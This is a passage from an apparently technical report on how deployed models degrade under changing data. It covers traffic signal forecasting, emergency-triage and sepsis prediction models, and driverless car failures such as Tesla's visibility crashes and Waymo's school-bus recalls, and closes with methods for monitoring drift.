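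This is partly because these models subtract the average of the recent readings and divide by their spread before forecasting. If a public holiday halves every reading, the rescaled numbers stay the same, so the forecast and its error both halve, even though a distance calculated from the raw readings would be large. A later morning peak may barely change the overall mix of high and low readings but can still spoil the forecast.

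The results of Bishi and colleagues make it unlikely that one distance limit will suit every model, but they do not directly refute a measure based on turning shares, because the study looked at forecasts and raw readings. For predictable changes, the date and time may be more useful than a distance limit. On San Diego weekends, a method that used them to choose between forecasts had an average error of 21.6 vehicles per 15 minutes, compared with 23.8 and 26.1 for the two pretrained models.

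### Learned control on real streets

Fixed timing plans are still the most common form of signal control, mainly because of cost and reliability, according to *Chat2SPaT* (2025). Learned systems are in regular use, but on a small scale:

- Israel's national road company has about 170 AI-based signals and wants all 750 of its junctions to be adaptive within five years, according to Globes' *The solution for Israel's jammed roads*.
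- A system in England's Tees Valley manages 196 sets of signals, according to tportal's *Ovo uskoro čeka Zagreb*.
- Beijing has AI timing at 19 junctions in its Haidian district, according to Beijing Daily's *北京19个路口上线AI红绿灯，拥堵指数下降约19%* (2026).

These total 385, while Transport for London alone manages around 6,400 signal-controlled junctions and crossings. Fewer than 385 may use learned control, since "AI" can refer to the cameras, the forecasts or the timing decisions.

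The operators' results are hard to compare. Globes reports that one Israeli junction saves drivers 771 hours a day, which would be about 5,400 hours a week. The six busiest Tees Valley sites together save about 5,000 hours a year. The operators may well have measured savings in different ways or against very different baselines.

British trials suggest that measured gains depend heavily on the baseline. In Greater Manchester, the technology company VivaCity claimed that its system cut journey times through a junction by an average of 23%, according to Future Transport News' *Vivacity's Smart Junctions Journey for Traffic Signals*. In Cambridge, the system was compared with MOVA8, a conventional controller that engineers had recently recalibrated. VivaCity's chief executive, quoted by Connecting Cambridgeshire, said that journey times for motor traffic were similar. Some of the gains elsewhere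 may therefore come from replacing outdated timings, which a city could also do by retuning its existing signals. A before-and-after figure also cannot show whether a gain will last once traffic changes.

### How delay becomes dangerous

Separate hardware prevents conflicting green lights, so poor signal timing mostly causes delay, which can grow suddenly. Suppose a side street lets through 1,800 vehicles per hour of green and has a green light 30% of the time, so it can serve 540 vehicles an hour. The queue stays manageable at 500 arrivals an hour, but at 600 it grows by 60 vehicles every hour. After one hour, a newly arrived driver waits nearly seven minutes for those 60 vehicles to clear.

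Long queues can lead to crashes. They can back up onto fast roads, and drivers who have missed several greens may be tempted to run a red light. The Federal Highway Administration also lists accidents and delay among the consequences of sensor malfunctions and the signal failures they cause.

Ambulances can often override the signals. Fast Company's *San Jose just made its buses 20% faster* explains that systems for emergency vehicles can change the lights immediately, while those for buses can only adjust the timing slightly. But if an ambulance is stuck behind 60 cars, the lights have to change early enough to clear the queue before it arrives. Detroit is testing a system in which fire vehicles and ambulances contact the signals before reaching them, according to CBS News' *Pilot program launched in Detroit to help first responders get through traffic* (2026).

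Pedestrians face a less visible risk because the controllers in Orem and in Kwesiga and colleagues' study optimise only for vehicles. After a change in traffic, they could keep cars moving by making pedestrians wait longer. In the earlier example of pedestrian waiting times, doubling the share of long waits would raise expected injuries from one a year to two, even if average vehicle delay stayed the same.

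## How patient data change and what that does to triage models

The mix of patients in emergency departments changes from year to year, and staff also change how they test and treat patients and record their data. Either change can make a triage model less accurate.

| Source of change | Example | Effect on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Case mix | The average patient gets older | More patients are of a kind that was rare in the training data |
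| New diseases | COVID-19 arrives | Familiar signs lead to different outcomes |
| Coding and record systems | A new menu splits "abdominal pain" into six complaints | Inputs no longer match the training data |
| Tests and treatments | A new drug lets some patients go home | Estimates of their chance of admission are too high |
| Staffing | Nurses on a short-staffed shift record fewer vital signs | Estimates rest on less information |
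| The model's own alarms | Staff treat a flagged patient, who recovers | The record makes a correct alarm look false |

Several of these changes can begin together and end at different times. *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms* describes a hospital that performed fewer planned operations in the first wave, while its anaesthetists began recording a score of patients' general health more often. After the second wave, the mix of operations was almost back to normal, but the anaesthetists kept recording the score.

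### Good ranking, poor calibration

Researchers usually measure how well a model ranks patients by the *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome gets a higher risk estimate than a randomly chosen patient who does not. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUROC does not measure calibration, since halving every risk estimate would leave it unchanged.

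Davis (2017), in *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, used records from US veterans' hospitals to compare seven kinds of model, from regressions to neural networks. Davis trained one set on admissions from 2003 to predict kidney injury that begins in hospital, and tested it on the following nine years. According to *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, these models' AUROC stayed at about 0.75, but they increasingly overestimated the risk. The share of patients with a kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%, so a model that kept predicting the 2003 average would be about 24% too high. Every model lost some calibration, but neural networks and random forests, which combine many decision trees, lost less than the regressions.

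EuroSCORE, a model that predicts deaths after heart surgery, increasingly overestimated them. In records of 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011, its average predicted mortality rose from 5.6% to 7.6%, while actual mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. By the end, it predicted 2.7 times as many deaths as occurred. Surgeons were probably operating on patients with more risk factors and getting better results.

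Neither of these models is used at triage. Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, describe a closer example, a model that uses triage data from a hospital in Perth, Australia. It predicts admission, not urgency, and the nurse's triage rating is one of its inputs. They trained it on 133,814 visits from 2016 and 2017, then tested it on 455,496 visits from 2018 to 2023.

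The model's AUROC was 0.860 in the training years and averaged 0.875 afterwards, so it still ranked patients by risk as well as before. But the average gap between predicted and observed risk grew from 1.2 to 4.7 percentage points. Adding up the predicted probabilities to forecast the hospital's bed demand gave an average error of 7.4 beds a day, when about 62 patients a day needed a bed.

In the training years, the error was only 0.04 beds, but the developers had fitted the model to those same years, so that figure understates its error on new data. Versions that they retrained every three or six months were still off by 4.0 to 4.5 beds a day. The model's age therefore accounts for perhaps three of the 7.4 beds of error.

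### When a fixed threshold no longer fits

Poor calibration can push a triage model past its miss limit even when its ranking holds. Suppose a hospital puts every patient with an estimated risk of at least 10% in level 1 or 2, and its limit is to miss no more than 5% of high-acuity patients. A new record system then stops passing on patients' earlier diagnoses, and for simplicity every estimate falls by 40%. The table covers 1,000 patients, or five days of arrivals:

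| Patients | High-acuity among them | Estimate at release | Estimate later | Level 1 or 2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 60 | 75% | 45% | Both times |
| 96 | 24 | 25% | 15% | Both times |
| 80 | 12 | 15% | 9% | At release only |
| 744 | 4 | 0.5% | 0.3% | Neither time |

The model still ranks the patients in the same order, so the AUROC is unchanged. But it now misses 16 of the 100 high-acuity patients instead of four, more than three times the limit. Specificity improves from 82% to 90%, so staff might welcome the shorter queue for urgent care. Lowering the threshold to 6% would restore the original ratings.

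When estimates are too high, a fixed threshold causes overtriage instead. In Perth, the model's sensitivity rose from 57% to 66% after the training years, while its specificity fell from 93% to 91%.

Changing the threshold cannot fix every decline in a model's performance. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* describes an intensive care model for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Researchers trained it on patients from 2008 to 2010 and applied it to patients from 2017 to 2019, with a fixed threshold of 10%. Among 100 later patients, 11 of them with sepsis, the model missed one more septic patient than it would have in the earlier years and raised seven more false alarms. Since both errors increased, the model had become worse at ranking patients by risk, and changing the threshold could only reduce one kind of error by increasing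 the other.

### Emergency admissions during COVID-19

Duckworth, Chmiel and colleagues (2021), in *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift*, trained an admission model on 40,309 adult visits to Southampton's emergency department in 2019. They then tested it on 37,367 later visits from before Britain's first lockdown and 4,726 from the weeks after it began. In those weeks, fewer people walked in with wounds and other minor injuries, so the remaining patients were older and more likely to need admission.

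The AUROC fell from 0.856 to 0.826, a statistically significant drop but a small one for such an upheaval. The drop was not yet measurable in the first few weeks of March 2020, although the patients had already changed.

Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, rose on average during the pandemic because more patients needed admission. A hospital could easily mistake this for an improvement in the model. Suppose a model identifies 75% of the patients who need admission. If 30% of all patients need admission and specificity is 80%, then 62% of alarms are correct. If the share needing admission rises to 45% and specificity falls to 75%, then 71% are correct, even though the model has become worse at recognising patients who can go home.

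Duckworth and colleagues found that the loss of performance took the form of more false alarms. This is partly because they set the model to identify 75% of admitted patients in both periods, which fixed the share it missed at 25%. A hospital that kept its old threshold could have had more misses, more false alarms or both.

### Declines in particular groups

Ranking can also get worse for some patients while it holds for most. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, studied 143,049 patients on general medical wards at seven Toronto hospitals. Their model predicts death in hospital within two weeks. This is not triage either, but the model uses the same kind of hospital records.

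When one hospital ordered fewer BNP tests (blood tests for heart failure), the AUROC fell by 0.26 for patients with diseases of the nervous system and by 0.12 for those with respiratory diseases. Not every laboratory change is harmful, as upgrading another blood test at two hospitals caused no detectable shift. The study's error margins reflect five training runs with different starting weights, not the number of patients, so the figures for rarer diagnoses may be less certain than the margins suggest.

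When Subasri and colleagues moved a model from community hospitals to academic ones, its AUROC fell by 0.05 for patients aged 65 or older and rose by 0.07 for younger patients. These changes would partly cancel out in an average over all ages. The gain for younger patients is doubtful, because a second measure, which is more sensitive to false alarms when deaths are rare, became much worse for them. The team detected no shift when they moved models from academic to community hospitals.

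A similar decline in triage could affect patients who do not speak the hospital's main language. Suppose they make up 10% of high-acuity patients, and the hospital replaces its interpreters with a translation app that records their complaints less precisely. These miss rates are invented:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Main language (90%) | 4% | 3% |
| Other languages (10%) | 5% | 20% |
| All high-acuity patients | 4.1% | 4.7% |

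The overall miss rate stays below the 5% limit. But with 20 high-acuity patients a day, the hospital would miss 12 speakers of other languages a month instead of three. Staff would notice the increase if they counted these patients separately. However, *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* points out that records often lack the information needed to do this. For example, a hospital that doesn't record patients' languages cannot count misses by language.

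### When an alarm prevents the outcome

A deployed model also changes the records people later use to judge it. In the earlier example of 1,000 arriving patients, 50 will need critical care unless someone treats them early. The model puts 40 of these in level 1 or 2, along with 95 others. Suppose prompt treatment then keeps 20 of the 40 out of intensive care.

The hospital's records now show 30 critical patients, 20 of whom the model had flagged. Its sensitivity therefore appears to be 67%, although it flagged 80% of the patients who were in danger. Only 15% of the flagged patients became critical, but 30% would have without early treatment, so the model's risk estimates look twice as high as they should be. If early treatment had saved all 40 flagged patients who were in danger, the model's sensitivity would appear to be zero.

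Retraining on these records could be dangerous. The new model would underestimate the seriousness of the warning signs by half and rate patients who have them as less urgent. Those patients would then miss the early treatment that kept earlier patients well.

This effect cannot explain the decay Davis found, because those models ran only on old records, so their alarms never reached a clinician. If a live triage tool overestimates risk, the patients may have changed, the alarms may be working, or both. Running a new version without showing clinicians its alarms avoids the problem only if no other version is influencing care at the same time.

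Sax and colleagues define high acuity as receiving a critical treatment during the visit. This is a partial solution, because a patient saved by early treatment still counts as high-acuity. However, a patient who receives an unnecessary treatment because of a false alarm also counts, which makes the model look better than it is.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, which supplies medical records software to hospitals, released a sepsis warning model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model scores patients in emergency departments and on wards every 15 minutes. It does not perform triage, but it shows what can happen to a widely used clinical model outside its developer's tests.

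*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports an AUROC of 0.63 for the model across 38,455 hospital stays. The model raised alerts in 18% of stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis, or 67%. About 12% of the stays with an alert involved sepsis. The model found only 183 septic patients who had not received antibiotics in time, so it seldom alerted staff to a patient they had overlooked.

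Epic replied that a higher threshold would suit doctors and nurses better because it reduces false alarms, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. A higher threshold would also miss more than 67% of sepsis cases. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's own analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise. The low score therefore doesn't prove the model had decayed since its release. It may have predicted billing codes well and the illness poorly from the start.

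Results also varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external tests of the first version of the Epic sepsis model with AUROCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

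Sepsis model alerts increased when COVID-19 arrived. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared alerts before and during the early pandemic. The University of Michigan's hospital paused its alerts in April 2020. The additional alerts were not necessarily errors, since many COVID-19 patients were dangerously ill, but staff who already know a ward is full of such patients gain little from an alert about each one.

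In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can adjust to their own past data. By August 2025, according to Epic, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026), Wong, Currey and colleagues ran both versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. The new version had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one.

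Although all four systems had adjusted the new version to their own patients, they needed very different thresholds to identify 60% of sepsis cases. The University of Michigan had to raise an alert at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta could set its threshold at 37. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed well over 40% of its cases. At each system's own threshold, 74% to 87% of the patients with an alert did not have sepsis.

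The alerts may also have made the new version look more accurate than it is. The study counted a patient as septic only if clinicians had ordered a culture and given antibiotics, and an alert can prompt both. The rate of sepsis stayed the same after the new version went live, which suggests that this bias was small. But the old version had been prompting such orders for years, so the comparison cannot show how many cases either version's alerts added to the count.

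### Clinical models that stay stable

Some clinical models remain useful for years. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* examined models for sepsis, delirium and kidney injury at different hospitals and found no significant change in AUROC over the years. Calibration shifted for sepsis and delirium, but not enough to affect clinical usefulness in an analysis that weighed correct alarms against false ones. In *Validation of a predictive model for hospital-acquired acute kidney injury*, Lehmann and Hedayati followed 9,104 COVID-19 patients at 19 hospitals, and their model stayed accurate through the Delta and Omicron waves.

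These results conflict with the evidence of decay less than they appear to. Davis and Williams and colleagues also found stable rankings, even though their models lost calibration. Whether that loss causes harm depends on how many patients have estimates close to a threshold. In the example with the new record system, all the additional misses came from 80 patients whose estimates fell from 15% to 9%. With a threshold of 5%, the same loss would not have changed any ratings.

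The choice of inputs probably also affects how long a triage model stays reliable. Lehmann and Hedayati's model relied heavily on chronic kidney disease and signs of inflammation, and it covered patients with a single infection over a fairly short period. In Perth, the recorded complaint and the time since the patient's last emergency visit shifted most, and both were among the model's six most important inputs. Heart rate, breathing rate and oxygen levels hardly shifted. A model that depends mainly on vital signs may therefore stay reliable longer than one that depends on complaint menus and past visits, although none of these studies compared the two directly.

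A model can also become outdated without any change in the patients if it predicts an outcome such as admission, which depends on free beds and hospital policy as well as on illness. Predicting a bodily event such as kidney injury avoids this problem, but Davis's models still lost calibration as kidney injury became less common.

Short studies can miss gradual decay. In Perth, the original model and the retrained versions performed about equally well in 2018 and differed most in 2022 and 2023. A hospital that tested its model for only one year after release would have had no reason to replace it.

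## How driving conditions and sensors change

The data that a driverless car receives can change because of its sensors, its surroundings or the way its operator uses it. But some failures on the road don't come from such changes. Floods, school buses and low sun existed before driverless cars, so software that handles them badly may have done so since its first day in service.

| Change in | Examples | Cars affected |
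|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Dirt, ageing, a knocked camera, a replacement part | Usually one car, or all of them if the maker changes the design |
| Surroundings | Fog, roadworks, new vehicle types and signs, drivers who have learned that robotaxis yield | All cars in the area |
| Use | New cities, motorways, night service | All cars on the new service |

### Dirty, misaligned and missing sensors

Small sensor faults can cause large errors. Suppose a camera sits 1.5 metres above a flat road, and the software estimates a pedestrian's distance from the angle between the horizon and her feet. At 50 metres, that angle is 1.7 degrees. If a knock tilts the camera by half a degree, the software puts her at 71 metres or 39 metres, depending on the direction of the tilt. If the camera turns one degree sideways, she appears 0.87 metres to the side of her true position, a quarter of the width of a typical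 lane. Learned detectors also use other clues, such as a person's apparent size, so their errors may be smaller.

A fleet's average can hide a fault in a few cars. Suppose a clean camera misses 1 pedestrian in 10,000 and a dirty one misses 1 in 100. If the cameras are dirty for 2% of driving time, the fleet misses about 3 in 10,000, three times the limit in the earlier example. Yet the model would meet the limit in a test with clean cameras. Retraining would be a poor remedy, because a model cannot detect a pedestrian whom mud on the lens hides completely. The operator has to clean the lens or take the car off the road.

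A replacement camera that records colours slightly differently changes the inputs immediately, even though the street stays the same, and an ageing camera changes them gradually. When a manufacturer removes a type of sensor from the design, it also removes a safeguard. In the earlier example, without the lidar, the camera would be allowed to miss only 1 pedestrian in 10 million, rather than 1 in 10,000.

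### Tesla's cameras in glare and fog

In mid-2021, Tesla began to replace its combination of cameras and radar with cameras alone. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the company also added software meant to recognise poor camera images and warn the driver. Its Full Self-Driving (FSD) system steers and brakes under a driver's supervision, so the driver is the remaining safeguard.

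NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's FSD in October 2024, prompted by four crashes in poor visibility. By March 2026 it had identified nine such crashes, which killed one person and injured another. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the software failed to recognise common conditions such as glare, or warned the driver only immediately before impact. Tesla's answers to NHTSA revealed further crashes in which FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

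A warning is of little use if it comes too late for the driver to stop. At 100 km/h, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 106 metres to stop. To avoid hitting a stationary car, the driver needs the warning at least 3.8 seconds before the point at which they would hit it at that speed.

Tesla began work on an update to the warning software on 28 June 2024, a day after it told the regulator, NHTSA, about a fatal crash the previous November. Tesla's analysis found that the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released it or which cars had it, and doubted that even the updated version warned drivers adequately. In March 2026 the agency moved the case, which now covers about 3.2 million vehicles, to an engineering analysis. It takes this step when it has enough information to suggest that a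 defect may be real and significant, according to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*.

In July 2026 the agency sent Tesla 24 more requests, according to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese report based on one by the news site Electrek. They cover Tesla's 2024 decision to change the poor-visibility warning from red to yellow and remove its sound. They also ask for material related to an internal document whose title translates roughly as "radar saves us".

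Tesla's camera-only design had this gap from the start rather than developing it through drift, since sun, fog and dust were on the roads long before 2021. The size of the gap is unclear. The investigation files do not include how many miles FSD drove in poor visibility, so nobody can calculate a rate from the nine crashes. The count may also be too low, because limitations in Tesla's data and labelling prevented a uniform search for such crashes. Without a comparison with similar cars that still use radar, it is also unclear how many of the crashes radar would have prevented.

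### Handing over control when the image changes too much

Software could also measure how far a camera image differs from the training images and give up control when the difference exceeds a fixed limit. Sikar and Garcez tested this idea in *Evaluation of autonomous systems under data distribution shifts* (2024), using neural networks that steer a simulated car. They recorded 21,455 images from two simulated circuits, then made every pixel brighter or darker by the same amount, up to 120 on a scale from 0 to 255. For each version, they compared the networks' steering with that of the conventional controller that had driven the car during recording.

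The network still followed the controller's steering when the pixels were 40 steps brighter. It barely did so at 80 steps, and at 120 it no longer steered properly. Sikar and Garcez therefore treat a shift of 40 steps in either direction as safe.

To recognise larger shifts, they count how often each brightness value occurs in two images and calculate the overlap:

H = Σ min(P(x), Q(x))

P(x) and Q(x) are the shares of values equal to x in the first and second image. The overlap H is 1 if the images have the same mix of values and 0 if they have no values in common. Sikar and Garcez propose that the software keep control only while the overlap between the camera image and a random training image is greater than 0.40, and that a human take over below that.

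An overlap limit of 0.40 separates large shifts from unchanged images well. In the paper's results for 20 pairs of images, every unchanged pair has an overlap of at least 0.61, and every pair with a shift of 80 has at most 0.38. But 14 of the 40 values at the supposedly safe shift of 40 fall below the limit, so about a third of those comparisons would trigger a handover when the steering was still acceptable.

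A uniform change in brightness is also much simpler than real dirt or glare. The overlap does not depend on where in the image a change occurs. If a splash of mud covers 5% of an image, the overlap with the clean version stays at 0.95 or higher, even if the mud hides a pedestrian.

Sikar and Garcez used recorded images, so a steering error did not change what the camera recorded next, and the experiment could not show whether the car would have crashed. On a road, a small error can move the car towards the kerb, where the next image is less like the training data and the next error may be larger. The study supports the claim that steering gets worse as brightness moves away from the training data, but a manufacturer would need tests with real sensors and a moving car to set a brightness limit.

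### Stopped school buses

Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus that displays its stop signals. In October 2025 NHTSA began investigating Waymo after one of its cars drove around a stopped bus, past the extended stop arm and close to students getting off. By then the fleet was driving about two million miles a week, and the agency thought similar incidents had probably already happened.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo attributes the behaviour behind its recall to a software release of 20 August 2025. Its cars already had a function that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. As a result, the software sometimes treated its own car as an obstruction while waiting for a school bus, and the car drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm.

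Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September, about a week after the release reached most of the fleet. In October engineers found out why more cars were passing school buses. Between 5 and 17 November they updated all 3,067 affected cars so that staying still for a school bus took priority over keeping out of other vehicles' way. Waymo knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions.

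Waymo's account suggests that an update introduced the fault. The surroundings had not drifted, since school buses were the same as before. The update also exposed an incomplete requirement, because the software had no effective rule that stopping for a school bus takes priority over clearing the way for it.

The August release may not explain every case. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Atlanta's schools counted nine such violations from May 2025 onwards. Any that happened before 20 August must have had another cause. Waymo met Austin's school district in December to discuss collecting data on the buses' light patterns, according to *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026). If Austin's buses look different from those in the training data, entering a new city may have contributed to the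 problem. Waymo's recall report does not mention this.

### Whether the school-bus fix held

After the fix, Waymo's cars committed at least four more violations in Austin by late January 2026, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. The district had asked Waymo to stop driving while school buses were operating, and Waymo refused. The company said its cars performed better around school buses than human drivers, who it said committed more than 10,000 violations a year in Austin. A fair comparison would need the number of stopped buses each group encountered.

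One of the later violations had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US transport accident investigator, describes a Waymo car that stopped correctly for a bus in Austin on 12 January. The car then prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while students were boarding. Five cars with human drivers also passed the bus. The November update could not prevent the assistant's error because it changed the software's priorities, not the assistant's judgement. A requirement to stop for school buses therefore also has to cover remote staff.

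In November 2026 the regulator opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo cars to find out whether the fix was adequate. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo completed the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The regulator keeps the total number of incidents confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), which also quotes Waymo as saying it has had no citations since March.

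The fix may have reduced the rate of incidents even though most of them happened after it. The August release was in wide use for only about two months before the update, while nearly a year passed between the update and the inquiry. Suppose there were 20 incidents in those two months and 30 in the following 12. Then 60% happened after the fix, but the monthly rate fell from 10 to 2.5. The fleet also drove more miles in 2026, so the rate per mile would have fallen further. Even 2.5 violations a month would be too many, however, because the law requires a car to stop for every bus.

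### Flooded roads and freeway roadworks

Waymo recalled its cars twice more in spring 2026. On 20 April an empty car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the software detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed the car and drove on. The detector had worked, so the software needed a rule to stop the car rather than a better detector.

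Waymo's recall covers 3,791 cars and software going back to March 2022, which suggests the gap was there from the start. On the day of the incident, Waymo restricted driving at times and places with a higher risk of flooding on fast roads. This narrows the operational design domain but doesn't make the software stop at deep water. It also depends on Waymo knowing where floods are likely, and a burst water main can flood a road on a dry day. Waymo was still developing the final remedy when NHTSA acknowledged the recall.

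The case of freeway roadworks is more complicated because the first response did not hold. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo gives this chronology:

- On 11 and 19 April, six cars in Phoenix drove past signs that closed freeway ramps and entered planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it kept track of closures and responded to them.
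- On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.
- On 16 June it began installing new software, and on 25 June it began to resume freeway service. By 29 June, every car capable of driverless operation had the update.

The April measures probably helped most with closures that Waymo knew about in advance. But the May incidents happened because the software either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. The June update changed both behaviours and made cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone. Waymo submitted this version of the report on 2 July, a week after it began to resume freeway driving, so the report is too early to be evidence that the June update worked.

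Roadworks can close a lane at night that was open at noon, but crews have always closed lanes, so a car that uses freeways needs to handle closures from its first day there. The recall covers only cars capable of driverless freeway driving, which makes the service a good example of how wider use reveals a gap that already existed.

### How wider use reveals gaps

A fleet can drive a long way before it meets a rare situation. Waymo passed 100 million miles in July 2025, according to NHTSA. By the formula used earlier for fatal crashes, a situation that comes up on average once in 100 million miles had a 37% chance of not having occurred by then. At the roughly four million miles a week the fleet was driving in spring 2026, it would come up about every six months. Waymo reportedly plans to expand its fleet fivefold to 20,000 cars, according to an October 2026 headline in Claims Journal. At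 the same mileage per car, the situation would come up about every five weeks.

These figures are reliable only if the new miles resemble the old ones, and miles on freeways or in rainier cities may not. Before opening a new service, an operator can list the situations that are common there but rare in its records, and test those first. Some situations affect the whole fleet at once, as when a power cut in San Francisco disabled traffic lights in December 2025 and Waymo's cars stopped and blocked traffic.

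### Why the cause decides the remedy

An operator that sees more failures each month may easily conclude that its model is drifting. Suppose the software mishandles 1 in 200 stopped buses and always has. With 200 encounters a month, the operator sees one failure. After it expands to new cities and has 2,000 encounters, it sees ten, although the software is no worse than before. Counting encounters as well as failures helps to tell the causes apart:

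| | Drift | Gap from the start | Fault from an update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures per encounter | Rise while the software stays the same | Stay level | Jump after a release |
| Old software replayed on old and new scenes | Does worse on the new ones | Fails on both | Does better than the new version |
| Main remedy | New data, retraining and continued monitoring | A new requirement with tests, and a narrower domain until the software passes | A patch or the previous version, and tests against past scenes |

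Replaying recorded scenes can't show how other drivers would have reacted if the car had behaved differently, but it takes little work compared with retraining a model for the wrong reason.

If an operator mistakes a gap for drift, retraining on recent data may not fix it. More pictures of floodwater would not have made Waymo's cars stop, because they lacked a rule for what to do after detecting the water. A monitor for input changes might not have flagged the school buses either, since they looked the same as always.

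The opposite mistake is to treat a continuing change as a problem that one fix can solve. A new rule for construction zones can make a car slow down among cones, but the operator still has to find out which ramp will close tonight. Waymo's June remedy therefore included both new software and better ways of identifying planned roadworks, and Waymo will have to keep identifying roadworks for as long as its cars use freeways.

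## Detecting change while the system is in use

A monitor tracks a model's inputs or errors while the model is in use and raises an alarm when they change. Inputs can be checked immediately, although a change in them may be harmless. Counting errors shows directly whether the model has become worse, but this has to wait until the correct answers are known.

### What each application can watch

In traffic control, it is practical to monitor both incoming data and forecast errors. The system that supplied Tonguz and Taschin's turn counts reports them every 5, 15 or 60 minutes, and a city can compare a forecast queue with the actual queue as soon as the forecast period ends. Signal timings are harder to judge because nobody knows what the best timings would have been.

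In triage, the inputs are available when the patient arrives, and the outcome follows a day or more later. If staff also have to code and check the records, the label delay can reach a week.

A driverless car receives images many times a second but usually has no record of which objects it missed. Engineers need about 80,000 pedestrian encounters labelled with the correct answer to notice that a camera's miss rate has doubled from 1 to 2 in 10,000. A thousand cars that each have one encounter an hour collect that many in 80 hours, but people would need more than 1,300 hours to check them at a minute each. A lidar can provide labels with little human work by detecting pedestrians the camera missed, but not those that both missed.

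| | Inputs | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic signals | Vehicle counts, within minutes | Forecast errors, once the forecast period ends |
| Triage | Age, complaint and vital signs, on arrival | Missed high-acuity patients, after a day to a week |
| Driverless cars | Sensor data, many times a second | Missed objects, if another sensor or a person supplies the answer |

Researchers disagree about whether it is better to monitor a model's inputs or its errors. Luo, Sinha and colleagues favour inputs in *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction* (2022), because performance can hold up until it suddenly collapses. Their example is a bolt that loosens slowly but still works until it falls out. Podkopaev and Ramdas favour errors in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021), because alarms about harmless changes cause delay and expense.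 A hospital can run both monitors and treat an input alarm as a reason to examine the data, not as proof that the model has failed.

### A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on patients' ages

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares two samples of one variable. A hospital could use it to check each week whether its patients' ages still match those at release:

1. Keep the ages of 10,000 patients from the time of release as a reference.
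2. Collect the ages of this week's 1,400 patients.
3. For every age x, calculate the share of patients aged x or younger in each sample, F₀(x) and F₁(x).
4. Find the largest gap between the two shares, D = max |F₀(x) − F₁(x)|.
5. Raise an alarm if D exceeds the critical value. With samples of n and m patients and a 1% false-alarm rate, this is about 1.63 × √((n + m) ÷ (n × m)).

For these samples the critical value is 0.046. If 40% of patients were under 50 at release and only 33% are this week, D is at least 0.07 and the test raises an alarm. With only one day's data (200 patients), D would have to exceed 0.116, so the test would miss a difference of 0.07.

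An alarm means that a gap this large would appear in only 1% of weeks if the ages still came from the same distribution. It doesn't show that the model has become worse. With enough data, even trivial differences trigger an alarm. If the hospital compared two years of 73,000 patients each, a gap of one percentage point would be enough.

The 1% rate holds only if patients arrive independently and the variable is continuous. Patients from a coach crash or a family with food poisoning don't arrive independently. Recording ages in whole years makes false alarms somewhat rarer, but Tonguz and Taschin point out that the usual significance results don't apply to traffic divided into eight phases. They therefore use the distance to measure the size of a change, not to test whether there is one.

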